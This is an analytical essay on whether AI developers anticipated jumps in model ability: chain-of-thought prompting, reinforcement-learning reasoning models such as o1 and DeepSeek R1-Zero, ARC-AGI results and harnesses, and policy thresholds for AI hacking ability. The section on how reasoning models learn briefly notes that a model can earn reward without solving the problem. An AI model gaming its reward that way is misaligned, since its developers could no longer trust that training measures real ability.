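Gwern concludes in *GPT 3* that testing "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", because another prompt might work where one has failed. The GPT-3 paper reported a score below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and better prompts raised it above 70 per cent. Failed attempts are still some evidence that a model lacks an ability, and they are stronger evidence if the attempts were varied and the testers skilled. Otherwise it would be impossible ever to show that a model lacks an ability, since someone can always blame the prompt. OpenAI's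 few-shot tests of arithmetic used only one style of prompt, so they were weak evidence that GPT-3 couldn't do longer sums.

Andy Matuschak's *Chain-of-thought reasoning* goes further, suggesting that developers may be unable to evaluate a model reliably before release, because a public model turned out a year and a half later to be much more capable than people had thought. The delay was shorter, since the players needed only weeks to find the trick. Their speed suggests that a larger and more varied group of testers could have found it before publication if OpenAI had given them access.

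It is also unclear how long OpenAI remained unaware of the method. Reynolds and McDonell thank OpenAI and Miles Brundage, the forecaster from the AlphaGo case, for access to GPT-3, so someone at OpenAI was in contact with people studying it by February 2021.

### Does the prompt supply part of the ability?

A commenter on Robertson's post objected at the time that a person who breaks a problem into easy parts has done some of the work, and added that the most impressive examples would be those where the human contribution was hardest to see. The objection applies well to Robertson's experiment, because he decided to use two copies of the model, told each what to do and corrected their mistakes. Even with this help, GPT-3 struggled with large additions.

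The objection that the prompt supplies the solutions applies much less to the 2022 papers. Wei and colleagues used the same eight examples for hundreds of different questions, so the prompt could not have contained their answers. Examples written by other people in other styles also worked. Kojima and colleagues' sentence, "Let's think step by step," contains no information about any problem. The same prompts did not help small models, so the large models must have had some ability that the small ones lacked.

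Colin Raffel, a co-author of the paper that defined emergent abilities, takes a position between the two. He told *Communications of the ACM* in "What Would the Chatbot Say?" that researchers cannot really separate a model's capabilities from its ability to understand a prompt. A larger model may do better partly because it interprets the prompt as the tester intended. This distinction matters little when assessing what a released system can do, because users will supply the prompts, but it matters more for the claim that GPT-3 had the ability all along.

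The evidence that the original GPT-3 could reason in steps is weaker than it may seem from the famous scores. Wei and colleagues presumed that the GPT-3 models they tested were InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Gwern notes that such training can itself teach a model to write out steps. The evidence from the original GPT-3 is mainly the players' dialogues and Reynolds and McDonell's examples, which include a wrong answer. Nye and colleagues' results add some support, because their largest model had only pre-training and still more than doubled its score on polynomials with worked examples in its prompt.

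Developers have since moved chain of thought from the prompt into training. According to Gwern, training on step-by-step text was standard by 2023 and had produced large gains, and laboratories now use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models write long chains of steps without being asked. How far those steps amount to reasoning is still disputed, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled. But models still depend on the steps. Gwern's directory lists a 2026 estimate by Woodruff and colleagues that the leading models succeed half the time on problems about three minutes long when they have to answer without a chain of thought.

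## What did laboratories expect from training models to reason?

Some OpenAI researchers expected a language model to do better if it worked on a problem for longer, but nobody on the team was sure how to train one to do so. When o1 showed in September 2024 that this was possible, the method itself surprised several of them. In 2025 the surprise was more about the speed of progress. Two months before the International Mathematical Olympiad, one OpenAI researcher saw no real chance of a gold-medal score, but the company's model achieved one. Between these events, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which its model R1-Zero seemed to learn to correct itself. That claim has held up only in part, because the model DeepSeek started from could already correct itself.

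### How a reasoning model learns

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model which kinds of reasoning steps lead to correct answers. Developers choose problems whose answers a program can check and have the model write many solutions to each. They reward the solutions with correct final answers, without grading the individual steps, and adjust the model's parameters to make those solutions more likely. They then repeat the process with new problems.

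DeepSeek's version of this method, called GRPO, scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same problem:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are right and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right answer scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely, including any useless steps. Over many problems, useful steps appear more often in right answers, so they gain the most.

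This might have failed for several reasons. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has only about a 28 per cent chance of at least one success in 16. A single reward at the end also has to guide thousands of tokens. The model may also find ways to earn the reward without solving the problem. DeepSeek's researchers had seen this happen when a neural network gave the rewards, so they used fixed rules to reward R1-Zero.

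### What OpenAI's researchers expected of o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and scored among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the country's mathematical olympiad.

After o1's release, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital asked three of the model's researchers whether they had always believed the project would work. Their answers, in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, were quite different. Brown had been confident in the general idea. He had built poker programs before joining OpenAI, and he knew that AlphaGo played worse than the best humans if it had to move instantly instead of searching for half a minute. He expected language models to benefit from extra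 time too, but said that "the actual path to get here was never clear" and that much of the earlier research had not worked out.

Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, had doubted that he would ever see a language model backtrack, which means noticing a mistake and returning to an earlier step, because such a model only predicts one token after another. Then a model trained with the new method outscored every specialised system the team had built for mathematics. When he read its solutions, he saw that it had written that it had gone wrong and should take a step back. Ilge Akkaya, who had joined OpenAI to work on robotics, said that for a long time the approach was "definitely not obvious".

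The team wanted models that could backtrack and had discussed at length how to produce them. Brown said they eventually tried letting the model think for longer, as a baseline, and that backtracking and self-correction then developed "almost emergently". Like the OpenAI Five team, they had expected their goal to need a more complicated method than it did.

All three researchers gave these accounts from memory, knowing that o1 had succeeded. But Lightman and Akkaya both admitted having doubted a project they were now promoting, which makes hindsight bias a less likely explanation of their accounts. Brown's early confidence has some outside support. In a later Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, one of the hosts recalled that Brown had visited the firm before joining OpenAI and talked about what would happen if a model could think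 for hours.

### R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek published its results in January 2025 and described the training in far more detail than OpenAI's researchers could. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents two models. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained. DeepSeek's researchers skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning because they hypothesised that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. AlphaGo Zero was based on much the same idea.

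The prompt instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separate marked sections. A rule-based program gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following this format. The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 answers each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

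On the 2024 AIME, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7 per cent. Early readers saw a lower figure for single answers, 71.0 per cent, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* gave in February 2025.

The answers also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though nobody had rewarded length. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, but DeepSeek's researchers attribute this to raising the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at that point.

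The "aha moment" comes from a solution by a partly trained version of R1-Zero. The model had squared both sides of an equation and rearranged the result when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to go through the problem again. DeepSeek's researchers called this "an aha moment for us" as well. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) quotes another wording of their remark, which describes it as an aha moment for "the researchers observing its behavior". DeepSeek's researchers also reported a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training, which they took to mark a distinct change in how the model reasoned.

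Most people who used DeepSeek's system used R1, the second model, which went through more stages of training. Its developers prepared examples of reasoning in a conversational, first-person style because users found that more engaging. They warn that R1's vivid reasoning "primarily" reflects their own engineering choices, not human-like intelligence. R1-Zero, which had no such examples, more often wrote "we" or avoided personal pronouns.

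### Was the self-correction new?

Two months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek had trained into R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. They gave it 500 mathematics problems with the prompt DeepSeek had used. The base model already produced a fair number of self-corrections. In one answer it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and in another it wrote "Aha!" when it found a useful identity. R1-Zero corrected itself more often, but the researchers found that this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

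Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in GRPO that could explain some of the growth in length. The method divides each answer's score by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both score −0.58, and one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, training penalises each token of the longer answer only a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed the division in experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers still grew longer as accuracy improved, but stopped growing once the improvement slowed. The experiment was far smaller than DeepSeek's, so it does not show how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answers came from the flaw.

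Attempts to repeat the training differed on when self-correction appears. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that its model was already reflecting on and checking its work by step 10, and that words such as "check" and "verify" then became steadily more common, with no sudden jump. The *SRPO* (2025) team saw little checking early in training and wrote that it was "surprised" by the gradual increase.

In the most thorough test, *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many openly available models. They examined 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never used the word. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the cases. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent while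 it wrote the word four times in 2.4 million tokens.

Reinforcement learning could make the word "wait" much more common if the base model already used it. OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of its training, wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pre-training. The rate rose to about 4 after a later stage that included examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 12.7. A large increase in "wait" is weak evidence that a model has discovered a new way to reason, because the model may be using a habit from its training data more often.

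DeepSeek-V3-Base probably already tended to write out its reasoning before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that its pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They say the model had been trained on a significant amount of written-out reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. This account is more modest than their description of the "aha moment" in the same paper.

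Some of the accuracy gains may also be overstated. Liu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family solved none of 500 mathematics problems with DeepSeek's prompt but 69 per cent with no added instructions. In one of Kou and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of a model of the same name rose from 16.9 to 76.0 per cent. Much of that gain may have been ability the prompt had hidden, although the two teams' test settings differed. This is less of a concern for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek's prompt made its own base models better at answering questions.

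DeepSeek's strongest claim is that training that rewarded only format and correct final answers greatly improved the model's performance on hard problems. Its claim that the model developed self-correction during this training is much weaker. The researchers may well have been surprised, but reading a few hundred answers from their base model would have prepared them for what they saw.

### From o1 to an Olympiad gold medal

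OpenAI's o1 had shown that the method worked, but not how quickly it would improve. OpenAI previewed o1's successor, o3, in December 2024. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter article published the same day, called it "far more unexpected than o1", because rumours had prepared people for o1 but not for such a large gain three months later. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems introduced that November, had risen from 2 to 25 per cent. The article argues that the simplest explanation was the same method at a larger scale. It was written by an outsider, and people at OpenAI may have had a better idea of what was coming.

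Expectations inside OpenAI are clearer in the case of the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, where some of the world's best school students wrote proofs for six problems over two days. OpenAI had aimed for a gold medal for years. One of the Sequoia interviewers remembered seeing that goal on slides that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, showed Sequoia in 2021, and thinking that it seemed very far away. She did not mention a target date, so her account does not show when OpenAI expected to reach it.

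Alex Wei, who led the 2025 effort, recalled that Brown asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win gold, and that he thought 2025 "really unlikely". He later developed a technique for training models on tasks whose results are hard to check, such as proofs. Colleagues were sceptical at first, and some remained so after early results looked good. The final push took a core team of three about two months.

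At about the start of that push, Brown offered to bet that the model would win gold. Another OpenAI researcher told him there was "really no chance" and said he would happily accept two-to-one odds against it. He would have lost two dollars if the model won gold and gained one if it did not, so the bet was good for him only if he put the chance of gold below one in three. The researcher then declined to bet because he thought it would be bad for the team's morale. Without a signed bet, the only evidence of his prediction is Brown's memory of the conversation.

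Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, said they still needed to improve quite a lot a month or two before the contest. Wei said that by the time it began, they thought they had a strong chance of success but were not certain of it. Brown said the result surprised even people inside OpenAI. Its researchers had therefore disagreed widely about the same model only weeks before it succeeded, as AlphaGo's developers had before the match with Lee Sedol.

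OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems. On the sixth, which Wei considered out of reach of any current model, it used a great deal of computation and then reported that it had no answer. Each problem is worth seven points, so five complete proofs earn 35 of 42, which was the threshold for gold that year. Three former medallists hired by OpenAI graded each proof and unanimously judged it correct. OpenAI also published the proofs in their original, hard-to-read form so that others could check them. Still, it matters that OpenAI chose the graders, because a single point deducted from any proof would have meant silver.

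Google DeepMind's model also scored 35 points, and the Olympiad's own coordinators graded its proofs. In 2024 the company's specialised systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had translated that year's problems into a formal language by hand, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025 both companies' models worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours a day. The 2024 result gave researchers a public reason to expect gold soon, but not necessarily from a general-purpose language model.

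### Mathematics since the Olympiad

Scores have continued to rise quickly. The Interconnects article quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who expected in 2024 that the hardest FrontierMath problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, added a harder group of problems called Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of Tier 4.

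Wei had warned after the Olympiad that a real research result takes about 1,500 hours, while a contest problem takes a brilliant student an hour and a half on average. When the interviewer asked whether models would be solving the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within a year, he said he thought they were "still very far away".

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. In October, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reported that the model behind the claim had also produced hundreds of other manuscripts. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI says the rest could contain errors. If mathematicians confirm that the September claim settles the prize problem, Wei's estimate will have held for about a year.

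## Did the jumps on ARC-AGI surprise the developers or only the observers?

Most of the recorded surprise at the jumps on ARC-AGI came from the people who built the test rather than those who trained the models. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that people find fairly easy and that language models failed almost completely until 2024. When OpenAI's o3 solved three quarters of them that December, François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the test, called the result surprising. OpenAI does not seem to have published a forecast of o3's score. In July 2026 it did say in writing that a score on the third version of the test had surprised it, but that score was lower than it had expected.

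### What a puzzle looks like

Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours.

Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, describes a puzzle that o3 failed and that he found easy. The rule is to draw a line between the single blue squares and recolour in blue every rectangle that the line crosses. In a small version, where 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red, two neighbouring rows of the first grid might be 1 0 0 2 2 0 0 1 and 0 0 0 2 2 0 0 0. In the second grid they become 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 and 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0. The line runs only along the first row, but the red rectangle also covers part of the second row, so those cells turn blue too.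 A solver who had only learned to fill the gap between two blue cells would get the second row wrong. Language models receive the puzzles in much this form, as rows of digits.

### What Chollet expected of language models

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a particular task, such as a board game, is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He therefore made every ARC puzzle different and based them all on simple notions that people share, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

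He did not think that larger language models would solve them. In his view, an ordinary language model stores many small procedures learned from text and applies the one that best fits the prompt, but cannot combine several into a new one for a new puzzle. His fullest statement of this view among the sources here dates from the day of the o3 result, but he had already acted on it. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop launched a contest with a grand prize for an open program that solved 85 per cent of a hidden set within tight computing limits. By December the grand prize was $600,000.

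Until then the scores had supported him. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method stayed at around 34 per cent. The scores of OpenAI's own models, most of them from a list by Knoop that Interconnects reprinted, were far lower until the reasoning models arrived:

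| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 (per cent) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 2020 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 2023 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2024 |
| o1-preview | 21 | 2024 |
| o1, high effort | 32 | 2024 |
| o1 Pro | about 50 | 2024 |
| o3 preview, less computation | 75.7 | December 2024 |
| o3 preview, more computation | 87.5 | December 2024 |

The figure for o1-preview is uncertain. Willison (2024), covering OpenAI's announcement in *Live blog*, recorded a chart that showed the model at 13 per cent.

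### The conditions of the o3 result

ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and Knoop founded to run the contest, tested o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. Chollet's report for ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), calls the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". It also describes several conditions that make the jump harder to interpret.

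OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without those puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

o3 also used a very large amount of computation. It made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the low-compute setting and 1,024 in the high-compute setting, which used about 172 times as much computation. In both, its final answer was the one it reached most often. By ARC Prize's token counts, each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra computation went on more attempts, not longer ones. Suppose the model finds the right answer in a quarter of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different. In 6 attempts there is an 18 per cent chance (0.75^6) that the right answer never appears, while in 1,024 it should appear about 256 times and easily win the vote.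 The score rose from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent, a gain of only about 1.6 points for each doubling of computation.

ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates several times because OpenAI had not priced o3 when it was tested. The current version of the report gives $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while Chollet and colleagues give $200 and $20,000. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was not the model ARC Prize had tested. At medium effort the released model scored 53 per cent on the same set, far above GPT-4o's score but only about the same as Knoop's figure for o1 Pro.

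Other methods had also been catching up. In the 2024 contest the best program scored 55.5 per cent on a separate hidden set, and a large combination of contest entries reached 81 per cent. Teams had written these programs specifically for the puzzles, so o3's score is still more impressive. But the jump from 5 to 75.7 per cent compares only OpenAI's models, and looks more sudden than progress on the benchmark as a whole.

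### What OpenAI's staff said

On the livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice-president of research, introduced the ARC result by saying "We have one more surprise for you". He meant a surprise for the audience, and he did not say what his team had expected.

Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI thought highly of the benchmark and had not done specific work on it. His sentence was garbled and included the words "we target", so listeners disagreed about whether he was admitting or denying that OpenAI had aimed at the test. A member of OpenAI's staff later said more clearly that the public puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that OpenAI had not fine-tuned the final model for the test. Both statements are compatible with o3 having trained on the 300 puzzles, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting the score as a by-product of general progress.

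OpenAI's staff had much more information than the audience. The other 400 public puzzles come with answers, so the staff could have scored o3 before inviting ARC Prize to verify it. They had also seen o1 and o1 Pro score well above GPT-4o. The verified score therefore probably did not surprise them much, but this does not show what they expected when they started training o3.

Chollet and Interconnects disagreed about what kind of advance o3 was. Chollet speculated that it searches through many possible chains of thought, guided by a second model that evaluates them, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves. That would partly vindicate him, since he had long favoured combining neural networks with a search for programs. Interconnects found no good evidence of such a search and argued that o3 used o1's method at a larger scale. The token counts fit this simpler explanation, since 56,000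 tokens is a plausible length for one long chain of thought. If the simpler explanation is right, the team at OpenAI could have seen o3 as the continuation of a trend, while Chollet saw a new kind of system.

### Melanie Mitchell's objections

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had helped build a related benchmark, ConceptARC, responded the next day in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*. She liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need almost no training on such puzzles, only a few examples of each rule, and little computation. The best contest programs of 2024 met none of these conditions, and she was surprised that they did so well. She thought o3 had broken at least the limit on computation by making more than a thousand attempts at a puzzle, and it had also trained on the public set.

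Mitchell had first called this "brute-force compute", but withdrew the phrase because a trained model generates each attempt intelligently. Chollet had already argued in his report that no amount of extra computation would have got these results from GPT-4. He also considered it legitimate to train on the public set, since that is its purpose. These replies reasonably defend the score under the contest's rules, but they don't answer Mitchell's main question, which was whether o3 had grasped the general ideas behind the puzzles or something narrower.

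Her example was a DeepMind program that played the video game Breakout very well, but far worse after researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. It had apparently learned which action suited which arrangement of pixels without learning what a paddle was. She wanted to see o3 tested on variations of each puzzle and on the same ideas outside ARC. The question was still open in September 2026, and *PotARCin* (2026) describes a test of whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones.

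Another objection, from *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that the puzzles represent a very specific kind of problem, in which the solver looks for the simplest rule and there is exactly one correct answer. Most problems outside the test are not like that. Chollet largely agreed about the limits of the result. He wrote that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and was not AGI (artificial general intelligence), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

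### ARC-AGI-2

In the same report, Chollet expected o3 to score under 30 per cent on the next version of the test even with heavy computation, while a smart person would score over 95 per cent without training. ARC Prize released that version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format was the same, but many puzzles combined several rules. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes around it and fit each into a hole of the same shape.

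The released o3, at medium effort, scored 3 per cent, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything below 5 per cent as noise. The forecast was therefore right, but it allowed for a much higher score than the model achieved. It also overestimated people. The 407 volunteers who tried the candidate puzzles solved 62 per cent of the test grids they attempted, although at least two people solved each puzzle in the final sets.

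The best score on the test rose from about 4 per cent at its release to 84.6 per cent in February 2026 and above 90 per cent by July. Smaller systems improved more slowly. The winner of the 2025 contest, a team from Nvidia, reached 24 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter model. The steep rise could mean that models had become much better at reasoning in general, or that developers had trained them on many similar puzzles.

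ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles played a large part in the jumps. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. This cycle can run for millions of puzzles, until the training covers the possible puzzles so densely that a hidden one is no longer really new. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both of the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it.

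ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that contained only digits and did not mention ARC or its colours. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. This shows that Gemini had seen ARC data in training, but it is much weaker evidence of training on mass-produced ARC-style puzzles, because the original puzzles have been public since 2019. If a laboratory did train on mass-produced puzzles, its developers would hardly have been surprised by the score, since they would have been working towards it.

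### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize changed the format for the third version, which it released on 25 March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but receives no instructions or stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

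The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, which is the median for people who completed each level without having seen the game before. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave humans 100 per cent and the best AI 0.26 per cent, and the foundation's April paper put the leading AI systems below 1 per cent. The human figure means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person matches the baseline on every level. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games.

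OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026, is the clearest record of what the company's developers expected on any version of ARC-AGI. They wrote that they were "puzzled" when their model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, because it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

They traced much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what information the model keeps. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as its own products do. Sol's score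 on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced a sixth as much output. ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness to compare all companies' models under the same conditions.

Five weeks before it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said publicly that the official set-up understated what its models could do. In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the standard harness and on one that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the other. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on OpenAI's version, which was better than its best result on the standard one. The 99.9 per cent result cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent result.

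TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large jump in one generation. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the harness behind the 99.9 per cent score as inaccessible to rival developers. This is misleading, because ARC Prize has published its testing code, and TNW notes that the harness relies on documented features open to any developer who uses OpenAI's models. Rivals can also build their own harnesses, as Nvidia did for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, taking it from 30.2 per cent to completing every level.

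ARC Prize admitted that, before the launch, its designers had wrongly expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even when they eventually solved a game. On the second harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concluded that the leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. The foundation reported its earlier expectation only after the result, but hindsight bias is unlikely to explain the report because the foundation was admitting a mistake.

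The April paper, published before the result, argued that a reasoning model can automate a field only if its training covered the field well and the field gives exact feedback on right and wrong answers. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against this, unless OpenAI had trained it on many similar ones. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change", and OpenAI printed his remark in its launch announcement. As with o3, the strongest language about an unexpected jump came from the testers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said instead that people might look back on Astra as the moment when AGI arrived. Knoop replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

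### How long each version lasted

ARC Prize does not seem to have given an end date for any version, though in December 2024 it promised "enduring" benchmarks. The contest's 85 per cent target is a convenient but rough measure of when a version was used up.

| Version | Released | What its makers expected | Score near or above 85 per cent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | larger language models alone would not solve it | 87.5 per cent, December 2024 | five years |
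| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3 would score under 30 per cent | 84.6 per cent, February 2026 | eleven months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | AI would need many more actions than people | 99.9 per cent, September 2026, on the second harness only | five months |

The first expectation has held up best. According to the April paper, language models that could not reason at length still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after its release. Knoop sees the other end points as signs of wider advances. In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2026), he linked the fall of the first version to the arrival of reasoning models and the fall of the second to the coding agents of late 2025.

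Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, so its makers spent more than three years preparing a test that lasted less than a year. AI systems have not yet solved ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but ARC Prize is already considering what should follow it, including tests of whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations.

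## Did developers foresee the hacking ability of the 2026 models?

OpenAI expected its models to become capable of breaking into computer systems, and late in 2025 it correctly predicted that one would soon reach the lower of two danger levels it had set. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a forecast of how large the jumps of 2026 would be. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was far better at attacking software than the company's previous best model, and Anthropic reports that it had not trained the model for this. The two strongest models of the spring were also well above the trend that a British government institute had fitted to earlier models.

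### Danger levels without dates

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide how to guard against dangerous abilities, in December 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the areas the policy covers. In the April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the level called High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the next level, Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

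A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

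These definitions describe the 2026 models' abilities fairly closely, so the kind of ability cannot have surprised OpenAI. But they don't show when, or whether, OpenAI expected models to reach the thresholds, because a company can write a threshold for something it expects next year or for something it thinks may never happen.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, seems to have given hacking less prominence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview compares the model with the policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that works autonomously, and covers cybersecurity in a separate chapter. Anthropic kept the model from general release largely because of its hacking ability, and explains in a footnote that the policy did not require this.

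### OpenAI's forecast of the High level

The best advance record is OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published on 18 November 2025. The company rated its new programming model below High but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". On 10 December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In these security exercises, the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The company wrote that it would plan as though each new model could reach High.

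OpenAI judged its next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, "very capable" at cybersecurity but still below the High threshold. On 5 February 2026, eleven weeks after the November forecast, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High.

The forecast was right, although "the near future" is so vague that the forecast would have been hard to get badly wrong. OpenAI could also help make it come true, as Hassabis could when he told Google that AI would beat a Go champion in two years. SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software flaws, and Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster 'Agentic' Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* adds that it was the first model the company had trained directly for this.

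It is less clear that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability that High describes. OpenAI uses three tests as early warnings: capture-the-flag challenges, a set of real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on a small network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that a model must pass all three to count as High, but that passing them does not prove it belongs there. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High because it could not rule that out, though it had no "definitive evidence". Sam Altman's announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), was less careful and called it the first model that "hits 'high'".

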